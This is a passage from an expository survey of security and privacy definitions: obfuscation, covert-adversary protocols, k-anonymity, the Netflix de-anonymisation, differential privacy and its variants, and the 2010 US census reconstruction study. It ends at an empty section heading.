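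Barak reports that later papers used a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation, to achieve many but not all of the hoped-for uses of virtual black-box obfuscation. For example, a company that wants to conceal a clever algorithm is guaranteed only that its obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. The weaker notion even conflicts with another hoped-for use, watermarking, in which a software vendor hides a mark in each copy of a program without changing what it computes. Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would defeat such schemes, because it makes marked and unmarked copies indistinguishable.

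### From a candidate to better assumptions

The 2013 paper also described the first candidate for an indistinguishability obfuscator. It first handled a restricted class of circuits, relying on a new algebraic assumption, then used fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to extend the method to all circuits. According to Barak, an early implementation of this kind of obfuscator turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes.

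Other researchers soon broke many of the early candidate obfuscators. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes a talk on a new construction at which a listener said he thought such obfuscators didn't exist. There was some reason for doubt, because an obfuscator has to make equivalent programs look alike even when no one has proved that they are equivalent. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a program that tests it on a given even number is equivalent to one that always answers "true", and the obfuscator has to make the two look alike.

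Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, based indistinguishability obfuscation on four assumptions that cryptographers had introduced for other reasons and had studied for years. Two of them concern the difficulty of solving linear equations with errors. All earlier constructions had needed assumptions that their designers invented for the purpose, several of which had failed. By then more than a hundred papers had used the notion. Rogaway judges a definition by whether other researchers can do interesting work with it, and by that standard this one had succeeded before anyone could build an obfuscator on well-studied assumptions.

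A long history of study is good evidence for an assumption but doesn't guarantee it. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 had always been in the mathematics. The 2020 construction is also insecure against quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan note in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (2025) that the lattice-based candidates meant to resist quantum computers all rely on new assumptions, many of them already broken. Given a standard lattice assumption, they reduce post-quantum obfuscation to obfuscating one class of functions. In a July interview in *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026), Yuval Ishai is fairly confident that post-quantum obfuscation exists but says that "the jury's still out".

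The weaker definition made obfuscation possible in principle, but no known scheme is practical yet. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation*, puts the running time of the best-founded schemes above λ¹⁰, where λ is a security parameter that designers usually set to 100 or 120. With λ = 100, the running time is above 10²⁰. Diamond iO, which Vitalik (2026) describes in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, is faster but still infeasible, and it rests on much less tested assumptions.

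### Semi-honest, malicious and covert adversaries

In secure multiparty computation, people who don't trust each other compute something from their private inputs, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing the inputs. The standard definition again uses a simulator. It compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted party collects the inputs and returns the results, and it requires that a simulator in the ideal version could achieve whatever an attacker achieves in the real protocol. Unlike virtual black-box obfuscation, this is possible, but what it requires depends on which attackers the protocol has to withstand.

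A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious adversary may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) found protection against semi-honest adversaries too weak for many purposes and protection against malicious ones too inefficient. They proposed a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but not to be caught. They had in mind companies and governments that would be embarrassed by exposure.

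Covert adversaries were hard to define. Requiring their messages to look statistically like those of an honest party would exclude an adversary who always sends 1 when the protocol asks for a random bit, even though nobody could prove cheating from a single run, since an honest party sends 1 half the time. Requiring the honest parties to catch every adversary with probability at least one half would be impossible to satisfy, because an adversary who cheats in only 1% of runs can be caught at most 1% of the time.

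Aumann and Lindell therefore require that if an adversary's strategy would let it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least d·p, where d is the deterrence factor. In the strongest version of their definition, the adversary may tell the imaginary trusted party that it wants to cheat. With probability d, the trusted party announces this to everyone and the cheater learns nothing. Otherwise, nobody notices, and the cheater gets everyone's inputs and chooses the outputs. In a weaker version, the cheater gets the inputs even when it is caught.

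### What the weaker guarantee saves

Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol builds on Andrew Yao's, in which one party encrypts a circuit for the function so that the other can evaluate it without seeing the values inside. Yao's protocol works against semi-honest adversaries, but a malicious party could send a circuit that computes something else, such as the other party's private input. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, the first party sends ℓ encrypted circuits, and the second opens all but one to check them and evaluates the remaining one. A single bad circuit goes unchecked with probability 1/ℓ.

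The first party could also sabotage the step that feeds in the second party's data, so that the protocol fails only if a particular input bit is 1. The failure would then reveal the bit. To prevent this, the second party splits each bit into m random shares. Together the two measures give

d = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ).

With ℓ = m = 3, d is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and with ℓ = m = 10, it is about 9/10. In the most comparable protocol against malicious adversaries, the parameter corresponding to ℓ had to be at least 680, although its designers conjectured that 160 would be enough. The covert protocol was therefore far more efficient for all but very small circuits, and only a constant factor slower than Yao's protocol.

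Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, instead used a dummy run, in a method that requires an honest majority. The parties first use a small, fully secure protocol to prepare two sets of encoded inputs, one real and one all zeros, without knowing which is which. They run an efficient semi-honest protocol on both sets and commit to the results. Then they reveal which set was the dummy and check every message sent in that run. A party that tampers with one run has a one-half chance of having picked the dummy. A simple version achieves d = 1/2 but needs a lot of computation. A more efficient version achieves d = 1/4 and uses about twice the resources of the semi-honest protocol, plus preparation that depends only on the number of inputs.

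### When cheating fails to pay

A deterrence factor of 1/4 means that three out of four attempts may succeed. Whether that deters anyone depends on the stakes. Let G be what a cheater gains if nobody notices, and P the penalty if somebody does, both compared with playing honestly. In the strong version of the definition, a detected cheater learns nothing, so an attempt is worth

(1 − d)G − dP

on average. Cheating fails to pay when (1 − d)G < dP, that is, when P > G(1 − d)/d. For d = 1/4, the penalty has to be more than three times the gain.

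In the weaker version, a detected cheater keeps what it learned. If that is worth the full gain G, an attempt that is detected with probability d has an expected value of G − dP, so the penalty P must exceed G/d to deter cheating.

| Deterrence factor d | Penalty needed if a detected cheater learns nothing | Penalty needed if it keeps what it learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | more than 3G | more than 4G |
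| 1/2 | more than G | more than 2G |
| 9/10 | more than G/9 | more than 10G/9 |

In the weaker version, even certain detection isn't enough unless the penalty exceeds the gain. Both protocols above meet the strong version.

Repetition doesn't change the threshold. A cheater who continues until first detected succeeds (1 − d)/d times on average and then incurs the penalty once. For d = 1/4, that is three successes on average, so the strategy is a losing one exactly when P is more than 3G.

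### Where each repair fails

Indistinguishability obfuscation makes no assumption about what the attacker wants, but it cannot hide a secret that every implementation of the function reveals. Anyone with an obfuscated version of the 2001 counterexample can still recover its secret by running one half on the other, and a threat of punishment would not change what the code reveals.

Aumann and Lindell's theorem holds for every efficient adversary, including one who doesn't mind being detected. But against such an adversary, it guarantees only that cheating is detected with probability d, and by then the private inputs may already be exposed. Concluding that nobody will cheat also requires the expected penalty to exceed the expected gain, and the protocol can't enforce the size of either the penalty or the gain. An anonymous participant, or a company about to go bankrupt, has little to lose.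 If a hacker takes over an honest firm's computer, the penalty falls on the firm. The gain can also vary while the penalty stays fixed, so a value of d that protects a routine auction may be too low for one worth ten times as much.

Even a few such attackers matter. Suppose each run has one participant who could cheat, and 1% of these participants do not fear detection. With d = 1/4, cheating succeeds in 0.75% of runs, however large the penalty. Raising d to 9/10 reduces the rate to 0.1%.

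Damgård and colleagues also rely on incentives for their efficiency estimate. An attacker can slow their protocol down by a factor that grows with the number of participants, without risking punishment. They expect attackers not to do this, because they would learn nothing and could not change the result. In an auction, that expectation is reasonable for a bidder who wants to see other bids, but not for someone who wants the auction to collapse.

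The argument for accepting these risks was that security against malicious adversaries required much more work, but the difference soon shrank. Damgård and Orlandi (2010), in *Multiparty Computation for Dishonest Majority*, achieved it with only a small constant factor more work than semi-honest security. Where that overhead is practical, a designer no longer needs to guess what an attacker fears. Similar progress cannot make virtual black-box obfuscation possible for all programs, because the 2001 theorem rules it out however much work the obfuscator does.

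## Anonymised records and differential privacy

Virtual black-box obfuscation required protection from an adversary that no obfuscator could withstand. Publishers of personal data at first made the opposite mistake of assuming too weak an adversary. A hospital or company that releases records wants researchers to learn from them without anyone finding out whose record is whose. Publishers usually deleted names, addresses and telephone numbers, which protects people only from an attacker who knows nothing else about them.

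### k-anonymity

In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees held medical data on about 135,000 state employees and their families. Believing the data were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records still contained each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes paying twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts next to each voter's name. Six people on the list had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that these three facts probably singled out 87% of the US population.

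Sweeney's remedy starts with the quasi-identifier, the set of columns that an outsider could match against another source. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values occurs at least k times. The publisher can achieve this by making values coarser, such as by giving only the year of birth and the first four digits of the ZIP code. An attacker with the voter list then finds at least k matching records instead of one.

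This adversary knows only the quasi-identifier, so the publisher has to guess correctly which columns belong in it. Sweeney explicitly assumes the publisher can do this, but concedes that the assumption can fail because the data holder "cannot always know what each recipient of the data knows". Policies and contracts are supposed to cover that case.

The definition also limits the adversary's goal to finding the right row. In Sweeney's example of a table with k = 2, two Black women born in 1965 share a ZIP code area, and both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis without learning which row is hers.

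### The Netflix attack

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict its customers' ratings. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, each with a date but no name. Netflix told customers they probably couldn't reliably find even their own ratings, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) examines how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

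Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm scores every record by how well it matches what the attacker knows. Rarely rated films count for more, since fewer people have seen them. The algorithm reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. This guards against false matches when the target isn't in the sample. To test it, they removed the target's record and ran the search again, and with high probability the algorithm correctly reported no match.

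They simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of the records. An attacker who knew only two ratings and their dates to within three days could single out 68%. In these tests, the attacker knew the correct ratings exactly and only the dates approximately. An attacker who knew no dates, but had six correct ratings out of eight for films outside the 500 most rated, could still single out 84%.

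It takes little arithmetic to see why so few ratings are enough. Suppose that any other subscriber's record has at most a one-in-ten chance of matching a randomly chosen rating of the target's. The expected number of other records that match all eight is then at most

480,189 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.005.

Every column belongs in the quasi-identifier, because a colleague may learn any handful of a subscriber's ratings from a chat about films. A publisher checking for identifying columns would miss this, since hardly any single rating identifies anyone. Netflix had not k-anonymised the data, which would have required making whole viewing histories identical, and most subscribers had no close match even when compared only on which films they had rated. The alterations to the data didn't help either. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the records of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had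 been changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

They also tried the attack with real outside knowledge, using public ratings from the Internet Movie Database. The site's terms limited them to a few dozen users, and they found two in the Netflix data. The best matches for those two scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. One man's private ratings suggested his political and religious views, which his public ratings had not revealed. This test was a proof of concept, and the figures of 99% and 68% apply to attackers who already have the ratings. It remained unknown how many subscribers had an acquaintance or a public profile that could supply those ratings.

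### The definition of differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006. It places a condition on the algorithm that produces the published output, and the publisher no longer has to guess which facts an attacker can look up. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) accordingly makes no distinction between sensitive and insensitive information. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

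Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The condition also holds with x and x′ exchanged, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. If ε is 0, the output cannot depend on the data. Some versions of the definition compare databases with and without one person's record, and others replace that record with a different one.

Adding random noise is a simple way to satisfy the definition. One person can change a count of patients by at most 1. If the publisher adds noise from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from zero, every published number is at most e^ε times as likely with that person's record as without it. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, which is one patient for ε = 1 and ten for ε = 0.1.

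Differential privacy limits a ratio of probabilities, whereas cryptographers usually require the adversary's advantage, a difference, to be negligible. Requiring a negligible difference here would make the statistics useless. If changing one person's record had a negligible effect, changing all n records in turn would still have almost none, and the output would be nearly the same for any data. An additive limit therefore has to be at least about 1/n. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows what such a limit would permit. An algorithm picks one of the n people at random and publishes that person's whole record. The adversary's advantage against any particular target is only 1/n, but somebody's record is always exposed. The ratio rules this algorithm out, because the output "Alice, diabetes" has probability 1/n if that is Alice's record and 0 if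 it isn't, and no finite ε allows that.

The version of differential privacy that practitioners use most adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The same example shows why δ must be less than 1/n. If δ were 1/n, publishing a random record would be allowed again. Kasiviswanathan and Smith find that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n.

### An adversary who knows every record but one

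The usual way to interpret ε is to imagine an adversary who knows everyone else's record completely. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, also let this adversary know the target's attributes, so that the only open question is whether the target is in the database. This is membership inference. The adversary starts with a prior probability p that the target is in, sees the output and updates by Bayes' rule. The update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by the ratio in the definition, so the posterior probability is at most

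p·e^ε / (p·e^ε + 1 − p).

With even prior odds and ε = 1, an adversary can guess membership correctly with probability at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%, however much computing power it uses. This limits its advantage to 0.46, which would be unacceptable for an encryption scheme.

Even odds are not where the adversary's belief can move furthest. The shift from prior to posterior is largest when the two lie equally far on either side of one half, which happens at a prior of 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). It is then

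(e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1).

For ε = 1, an adversary with a prior of about 0.38 can reach a posterior of 0.62, a shift of about 0.245. From a prior of 0.5, the largest shift is 0.231.

| ε | Most correct guesses from even odds | Largest shift in probability | Prior at which it occurs | A prior of 1 in 10,000 can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.011% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.245 | 0.38 | 0.027% |
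| 3 | 95% | 0.635 | 0.18 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.987 | 0.007 | 69% |

The last column is relevant to some critics' argument that differential privacy measures the wrong thing, because people care about absolute risk and won't mind if a tiny probability triples. Kazan and colleagues answer that bounding the ratio also bounds the difference, whatever the prior.

Someone close to such a knowledgeable adversary could exist in a small office. Kazan and colleagues imagine a survey that asks employees whether their manager supports them, and a manager who is sure that all but one will answer yes. An exact count would reveal the remaining employee's answer. With ε = 0.1, a manager who starts out 50% confident that this employee will answer yes ends up between 47.5% and 52.5% confident.

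The guarantee also weakens predictably when a publisher releases several outputs about the same people, because their ε values add up. After one release with ε = 1, a second raises the limit on correct guesses from 73% to 88%. This matters when a company collects data continually. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, cite research that found Apple using an ε of 16 per day, and call this "differential privacy theater". At that level, a single day's output could multiply an adversary's odds by almost nine million.

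### Correlated records

An adversary who knows fewer of the records can sometimes learn more about a person from the published data. Suppose a town publishes its number of flu cases with ε = 0.1. Bob lives in a household of ten, and an attacker who knows about everyone outside it believes that either all ten have caught the flu or none have, with even odds. The two possible counts differ by ten, so the published number can be up to e^(10 × 0.1) = e times as likely in one case as in the other. The attacker can therefore become 73% sure that Bob is ill, compared with the 52.5% the table gives for this ε. An adversary who knew every record but Bob's would learn nothing new about him, because the other nine household records already reveal whether he is ill.

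Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that no method can both publish useful information and protect people from attackers with arbitrary beliefs, a general limit that they named "no free lunch" and cite in *Pufferfish*. For example, an attacker might be convinced that Bob has cancer if and only if 10,000 other people in the database do. To hide Bob's status from this attacker, a method must hide whether the database contains no cancer patients or 10,001, which makes the statistics worthless. In *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy* (2012), they formalise and prove the statement that differential privacy assumes independence between records.

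Kasiviswanathan and Smith defend differential privacy by changing which of the adversary's beliefs are compared. In their example, a study links smoking to lung disease, and an insurer that reads it raises every smoker's premiums, including Alice's. The insurer has learned something about Alice, but it would have learned the same thing if she had stayed out of the study. No study could prevent this and still be useful. They therefore compare the adversary's posterior after the real release with the posterior it would have had if the algorithm had run with Alice's record replaced by a default value. They prove that differential privacy keeps the two close for every prior, including priors under which records are correlated.

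The same comparison applies to Bob. If he had refused to take part, the count would still have included the other nine members of his household, and the attacker would have reached almost the same conclusion. Differential privacy is therefore a good guide to whether Bob should take part.

Differential privacy is less helpful to the town in deciding whether to publish. The release can harm Bob, and he could not have prevented that harm by refusing to take part. Few people would say the smoking result breaches Alice's privacy, but an inference about one household comes much closer to a breach, and the mathematics treats both alike. Somebody has to decide how small a group must be for a fact about it to count as a fact about its members.

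The town could protect whole households instead of individuals. To keep the attacker at 52.5%, it would have to hide a change of ten cases as effectively as it now hides a change of one, so the average noise would rise from 10 cases to 100. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) notes that treating a correlated group as a single entry works, but the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows.

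### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's alternative is to make the assumptions explicit and let an expert on the data choose them. The expert lists the possible secrets, pairs them up to say which ones an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and specifies a set of probability distributions over databases. Each distribution θ stands for an attacker with those beliefs. An algorithm M satisfies the definition if, for every such θ, every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂ that θ considers possible, and every output w,

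Pr[M(Data) = w | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = w | s₂, θ],

and the same with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. Here the probability covers both the noise and the attacker's uncertainty about the data. An attacker who thinks s₁ three times as likely as s₂ will still think it between 3e^−ε and 3e^ε times as likely after seeing the output.

The pairs allow finer distinctions than differential privacy does. A hospital can pair "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but leave out the pair "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy". The release may then reveal that Bob is ill but must not help anyone work out which disease he has.

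The choice of distributions determines how strong the adversary is. If the set contains every possible distribution, the no-free-lunch result applies and the publisher can release almost nothing. If it contains every distribution under which records are independent, the definition matches differential privacy, as *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) also notes. A set between these extremes can include attackers who know that flu spreads within households but exclude those who think 10,000 strangers share Bob's diagnosis. Bayesian differential privacy is one such choice. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020) describes it as the special case in which the secrets are the possible values of each record and the data are generated by a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which.

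This flexibility has drawbacks. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that an expert who specifies only one prior gets a bad definition, because it offers no assurance against attackers with different beliefs. Guarantees for separate releases combine only under certain conditions. Suitable algorithms are also harder to design. In 2021, *Private Graph Data Release* identified only one general method, which extends the Laplace method by scaling the noise to the assumed correlations.

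### Letting the attacker's ignorance replace noise

Pufferfish can add attackers that differential privacy leaves out, while other definitions remove the attacker who knows every record but one, on the grounds that almost nobody knows that much. Breutigam and Reischuk (2025), in *Statistical Privacy*, call that scenario a worst case that rarely occurs in practice, and consider the accuracy lost by protecting against it too severe in many applications. Their adversary knows the distribution each record comes from but not the records themselves. In an earlier definition, noiseless privacy, the publisher returns exact answers and relies only on the adversary's uncertainty about the records. Statistical privacy also lets the publisher add noise or use a random sample of the records when that uncertainty isn't enough.

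The gain can be large. Suppose a database covers 1,000 people, each of whom independently has a disease with probability 10%, and the attacker knows only this. The owner publishes the exact number of cases, c. If Bob has the disease, the other 999 people account for c − 1 cases; if he doesn't, they account for c. The ratio of these two probabilities is

9c/(1,000 − c).

At the expected count of 100, the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing about Bob. At 120, about two standard deviations higher, the ratio is 1.23, which differential privacy with ε ≈ 0.2 would also allow. But differential privacy would require adding noise averaging about five cases to the count, and here the published count is exact.

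Now suppose the attacker knows the status of 990 of the other people. Subtracting their cases leaves a count for ten people, including Bob. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, that count is zero, and the attacker knows that Bob is healthy. An attacker who knows the status of all 999 others always learns Bob's. Breutigam and Reischuk's definition can account for known records only if the publisher anticipates how many there are.

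A second query can reveal the same information without any extra knowledge of other people's health. The attacker asks how many people have the disease, then how many people with the disease differ from Bob in ZIP code, birth date or sex. Either answer alone reveals little about Bob. But if nobody else in the database shares all three, the answers differ by 1 if Bob has the disease and are equal if he doesn't. Breutigam and Reischuk analyse only single queries and leave repeated ones to later work.

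Their case is strongest for a single release about people whose records nobody else holds. It is weaker for data that stay public, because the publisher has to predict what attackers will know years later. Netflix underestimated how much outside data attackers could obtain within a year. Narayanan and Shmatikov observed in 2019 that designers often make this mistake, and that attacks only improve.

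### Stated priors and goals

Other researchers also assume an adversary who knows everyone else's record, but specify more precisely what it already knows about the target and what it wants to learn. The 73% figure for ε = 1 applies to an adversary guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question from even odds. A bank may worry more about someone recovering a customer's password, which is much harder to guess.

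*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) bounds the success of several kinds of attack with one formula. An attack's baseline is its best chance of success without the release. With the release, its chance of success is at most the rate at which the best membership test correctly detects members when its false-alarm rate equals that baseline. With ε = 1, an attacker who would otherwise guess a secret with probability 1% can raise this to at most 2.7%.

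Kulynych and colleagues' method also uses more information about the noise than ε contains. An ε may be large only because of outputs that almost never occur. For the state-level release of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, a standard conversion gives an upper bound of more than 99 percentage points on the increase in an attacker's success. An earlier numerical method gives 73 points, and theirs gives 52. All three calculations use the same noise and differ only in how tight the bound is. Kulynych and colleagues report that publishers who use the tighter bound can add about 20% less noise at the same level of risk, even if the attacker knows everyone else's record.

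*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) extends such bounds to attacks on many people at once and to attackers who need only an approximate reconstruction. Suppose an attacker tries to guess 1,000 people's passwords and, without the release, would have a 1% chance of getting each one right, for an expected ten successes. A release with ε = 1 raises the expected number to at most 27. Swanberg and colleagues prefer such bounds to the common practice of checking whether known attacks fail. Reconstruction attacks on trained models have failed even with ε in the hundreds or far higher, but a better attack could succeed.

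Misjudging the attacker does much less harm under differential privacy than under statistical privacy. Suppose the publisher assumes that an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing a password, and that the release can raise this to 2.7%. If the attacker's chance is already 50%, the release can raise it to 73%. That is a serious error, but the attacker still isn't certain, whereas an exact count would make an attacker who knows the other records certain. Correlations in the data remain a problem for both approaches. Swanberg and colleagues require the targets' data to be independent and acknowledge that the standard guarantee "inherently breaks down" otherwise.

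All these methods convert a given ε into a risk. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) starts from an acceptable risk and derives ε. It uses the ratio of the odds an adversary would give to a sensitive fact, such as a cancer diagnosis, if the person is in the data to the odds if the person isn't. Before any release, this ratio is 1 when taking part has nothing to do with the disease, and it can be higher when a study deliberately recruits patients. The publisher decides how much a release may multiply the ratio at each starting value. In the paper's example, the limit is a factor of ten for adversaries who start with a very low ratio, two for those who start at 1, and up to five for those who start higher.

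The publisher then uses the smallest ε that any part of this profile requires. The strictest limit in the example is a factor of two. Pathiraja and Reiter define differential privacy in terms of adding or removing a record, so replacing one record with another can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(2ε). An ε of ln(2)/2, or about 0.35, therefore meets this limit.

The publisher doesn't need to know which prior the adversary has, since the profile covers all of them. But the calculation assumes the adversary's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on the target's record. Pathiraja and Reiter consider this reasonable for cancer status in a large database. They warn that it can fail in a small one if the adversary knows the total number of patients, because then learning about one person changes what the adversary should believe about the rest.

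## The United States census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its researchers simulated an attack on the 2010 tables and found that an outsider could work out individuals' answers. Several demographers and privacy researchers objected that the simulated attacker did little better than someone guessing from the make-up of the neighbourhood. The dispute was still unresolved in June 2026, when the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned differential privacy.

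Title 13, a federal law, requires the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. In 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the recorded locations of some households. It kept the swapped file secret and released individual records for only a 10% sample of people, giving their locations only as areas of at least 100,000 residents. But it published tables from the same file for every census block, which can have a single resident. The Bureau assumed that combining records into tables hid individuals well enough.

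### Rebuilding records from tables

Suppose a block has three residents and the census tables give these counts. (The census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race.)

| Table | Counts for the block |
|---|---|
| Sex by age | One man aged 67–69, two women aged 30–34 |
| Sex by age, White residents | One man aged 67–69 |
| Sex by age, Black residents | One woman aged 30–34 |
| Sex by age, Asian residents | One woman aged 30–34 |
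| Sex by age, Hispanic residents | One woman aged 30–34 |
| Race of Hispanic residents | One Black resident |

The first five tables don't show which woman is Hispanic. With the last table added, the residents can only be a non-Hispanic White man, a Black Hispanic woman, and a non-Hispanic Asian woman. No single table contains these records, but they can be worked out from all the tables together.

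An attacker who has a list of the residents' names, sexes and ages can now attach a race to the man's name. But the list has two women in their early thirties, and the attacker can only guess which record belongs to which woman. So re-identification, which attaches names to records, needs outside data and can fail even when the reconstruction is perfect.

For larger blocks, the attacker needs software. Every published count is a sum over the unknown records, so the attacker writes an equation for each count and uses an optimisation program to find whole-number solutions. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) works through a real block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, and shows that only one solution exists. Twelve residents are Black and four are White. One of the White residents is the only man aged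 67–69. Two more are the only women aged 70–74, so an attacker learns the race of both without knowing which record is whose, as in Sweeney's example of two patients who both had hypertension. The fourth is one of three women aged 55–59, and the other two are Black, so her sex and age group don't reveal her race.

### The attack on the 2010 census

Abowd and colleagues, who published their final version in 2025, all did the research as employees or contractors of the Census Bureau. They rebuilt a record for each of 308.7 million people from 34 sets of tables, which contain about 5 billion of the 150 billion statistics published from the 2010 census. Each record gave the person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). Two of the tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups in every block, so the rebuilt records could be wrong only about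 race, ethnicity and exact age within a group.

If many different sets of records fit the same tables, an attacker can't tell which is right, so the researchers calculated how far any two solutions could differ. When age is given by group, only one solution exists for 70% of inhabited blocks, which have 97.2 million residents (31% of the population). Across the whole country, no other solution could differ from the true contents of the swapped file in more than 20.1% of records. Extra tables help the attacker, since without two of the 34, only 65% of blocks, with 82.9 million people, have a single solution.

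An attacker can do this calculation with public data alone, but it proves only that the rebuilt records match the swapped file, which contains errors introduced by swapping. When Abowd and colleagues compared the 308.7 million rebuilt records with the original answers, 91.9% matched a real resident of the same block on sex, age group, race and ethnicity. When they used exact age instead of age group, 46.6% matched. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau had swapped more heavily, the match rate using age group was 74.0% among 8.1 million people.

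To attach names, they gave the attacker one of two outside files. One combined data the Bureau had bought from four commercial vendors around 2010. Of its 286.7 million usable records, only 106.3 million (37.1%) matched the census on block, sex and age group. The other file represented the best data an attacker could have. It contained the identity, block, sex and age of 276.0 million people, taken from the confidential census answers. The attacker had to get race and ethnicity from the reconstruction.

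With the commercial file, the attacker matched 166.1 million of the 286.7 million entries (57.9%) to a rebuilt record. The match gave the right race and ethnicity for 68.5 million real residents, or 41.2% of the matches and 23.9% of the file. With the best file, the attacker matched 267.8 million of 276.0 million people (97.0%) and was right about 208.5 million, or 77.9% of the matches and 75.5% of the file.

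### Guessing from the neighbours

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, and separately Paul Francis, argued in 2022 that guessing could produce results like these. Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argued in 2023 that reconstruction is harder than the Bureau suggested and differs from re-identification. Abowd and colleagues also address an older defence, plausible deniability, under which people count as protected as long as an attacker cannot be certain whose data a statistic contains. An outsider has no copy of the confidential answers, so they cannot check a match without more information, for example from fieldwork.

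Abowd and colleagues compared their attacker with two guessers. One gives everybody the most common combination of race and ethnicity in their block, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's mix. The researchers also looked separately at the most exposed people, whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination in their block, who are the only resident there of their sex and age group, and whose block has only one solution.

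| Group and method | Correct with commercial data | Correct with the best data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, reconstruction | 68.5 of 166.1 million (41.2%) | 208.5 of 267.8 million (77.9%) |
| Everyone, most common answer | 76.3 of 166.1 million (45.9%) | 205.1 of 267.8 million (76.6%) |
| Everyone, proportional guess | 66.3 of 166.1 million (39.9%) | 177.7 of 267.8 million (66.3%) |
| Most exposed, reconstruction | 560,000 of 587,000 (95.4%) | 2.30 of 2.42 million (95.2%) |
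| Most exposed, most common answer | 21,000 of 649,000 (3.3%) | 61,000 of 2.42 million (2.5%) |
| Most exposed, proportional guess | 136,000 of 649,000 (20.9%) | 488,000 of 2.42 million (20.2%) |

The critics are right about the population as a whole. When the attacker uses commercial data, guessing the most common answer is even right more often than the reconstruction. Errors in the commercial data limited every method, so even an attacker who had the confidential census file would have been right in only 49.4% of 167.5 million attempts.

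Abowd and colleagues reply that these totals measure the wrong thing. Like Kasiviswanathan and Smith, they count as a breach only what the attacker learns because the target's record was included. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents described themselves as White alone in 2020, anyone can guess with high confidence that a particular resident is White, whether or not that person answered the census. Testing for such breaches directly would mean repeating the swapping, the tables and the attack for every person, so they looked instead at people whose characteristics are hard to guess from their neighbours'. For these people, the reconstruction was right 95% of the time.

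The Alabama block shows how both sides can be right. Guessing "Black" for everyone is correct for 12 of the 16 residents, or 75%. If the Bureau swapped no household there, an attacker with a perfect list of names gets 13 residents right for certain and, on average, 1⅔ of the three women aged 55–59, for a total of 92%. That is a modest improvement overall, but the attacker gets an average of 3⅓ of the four White residents right, and guessing "Black" gets none of them.

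### What the two sides disagree about

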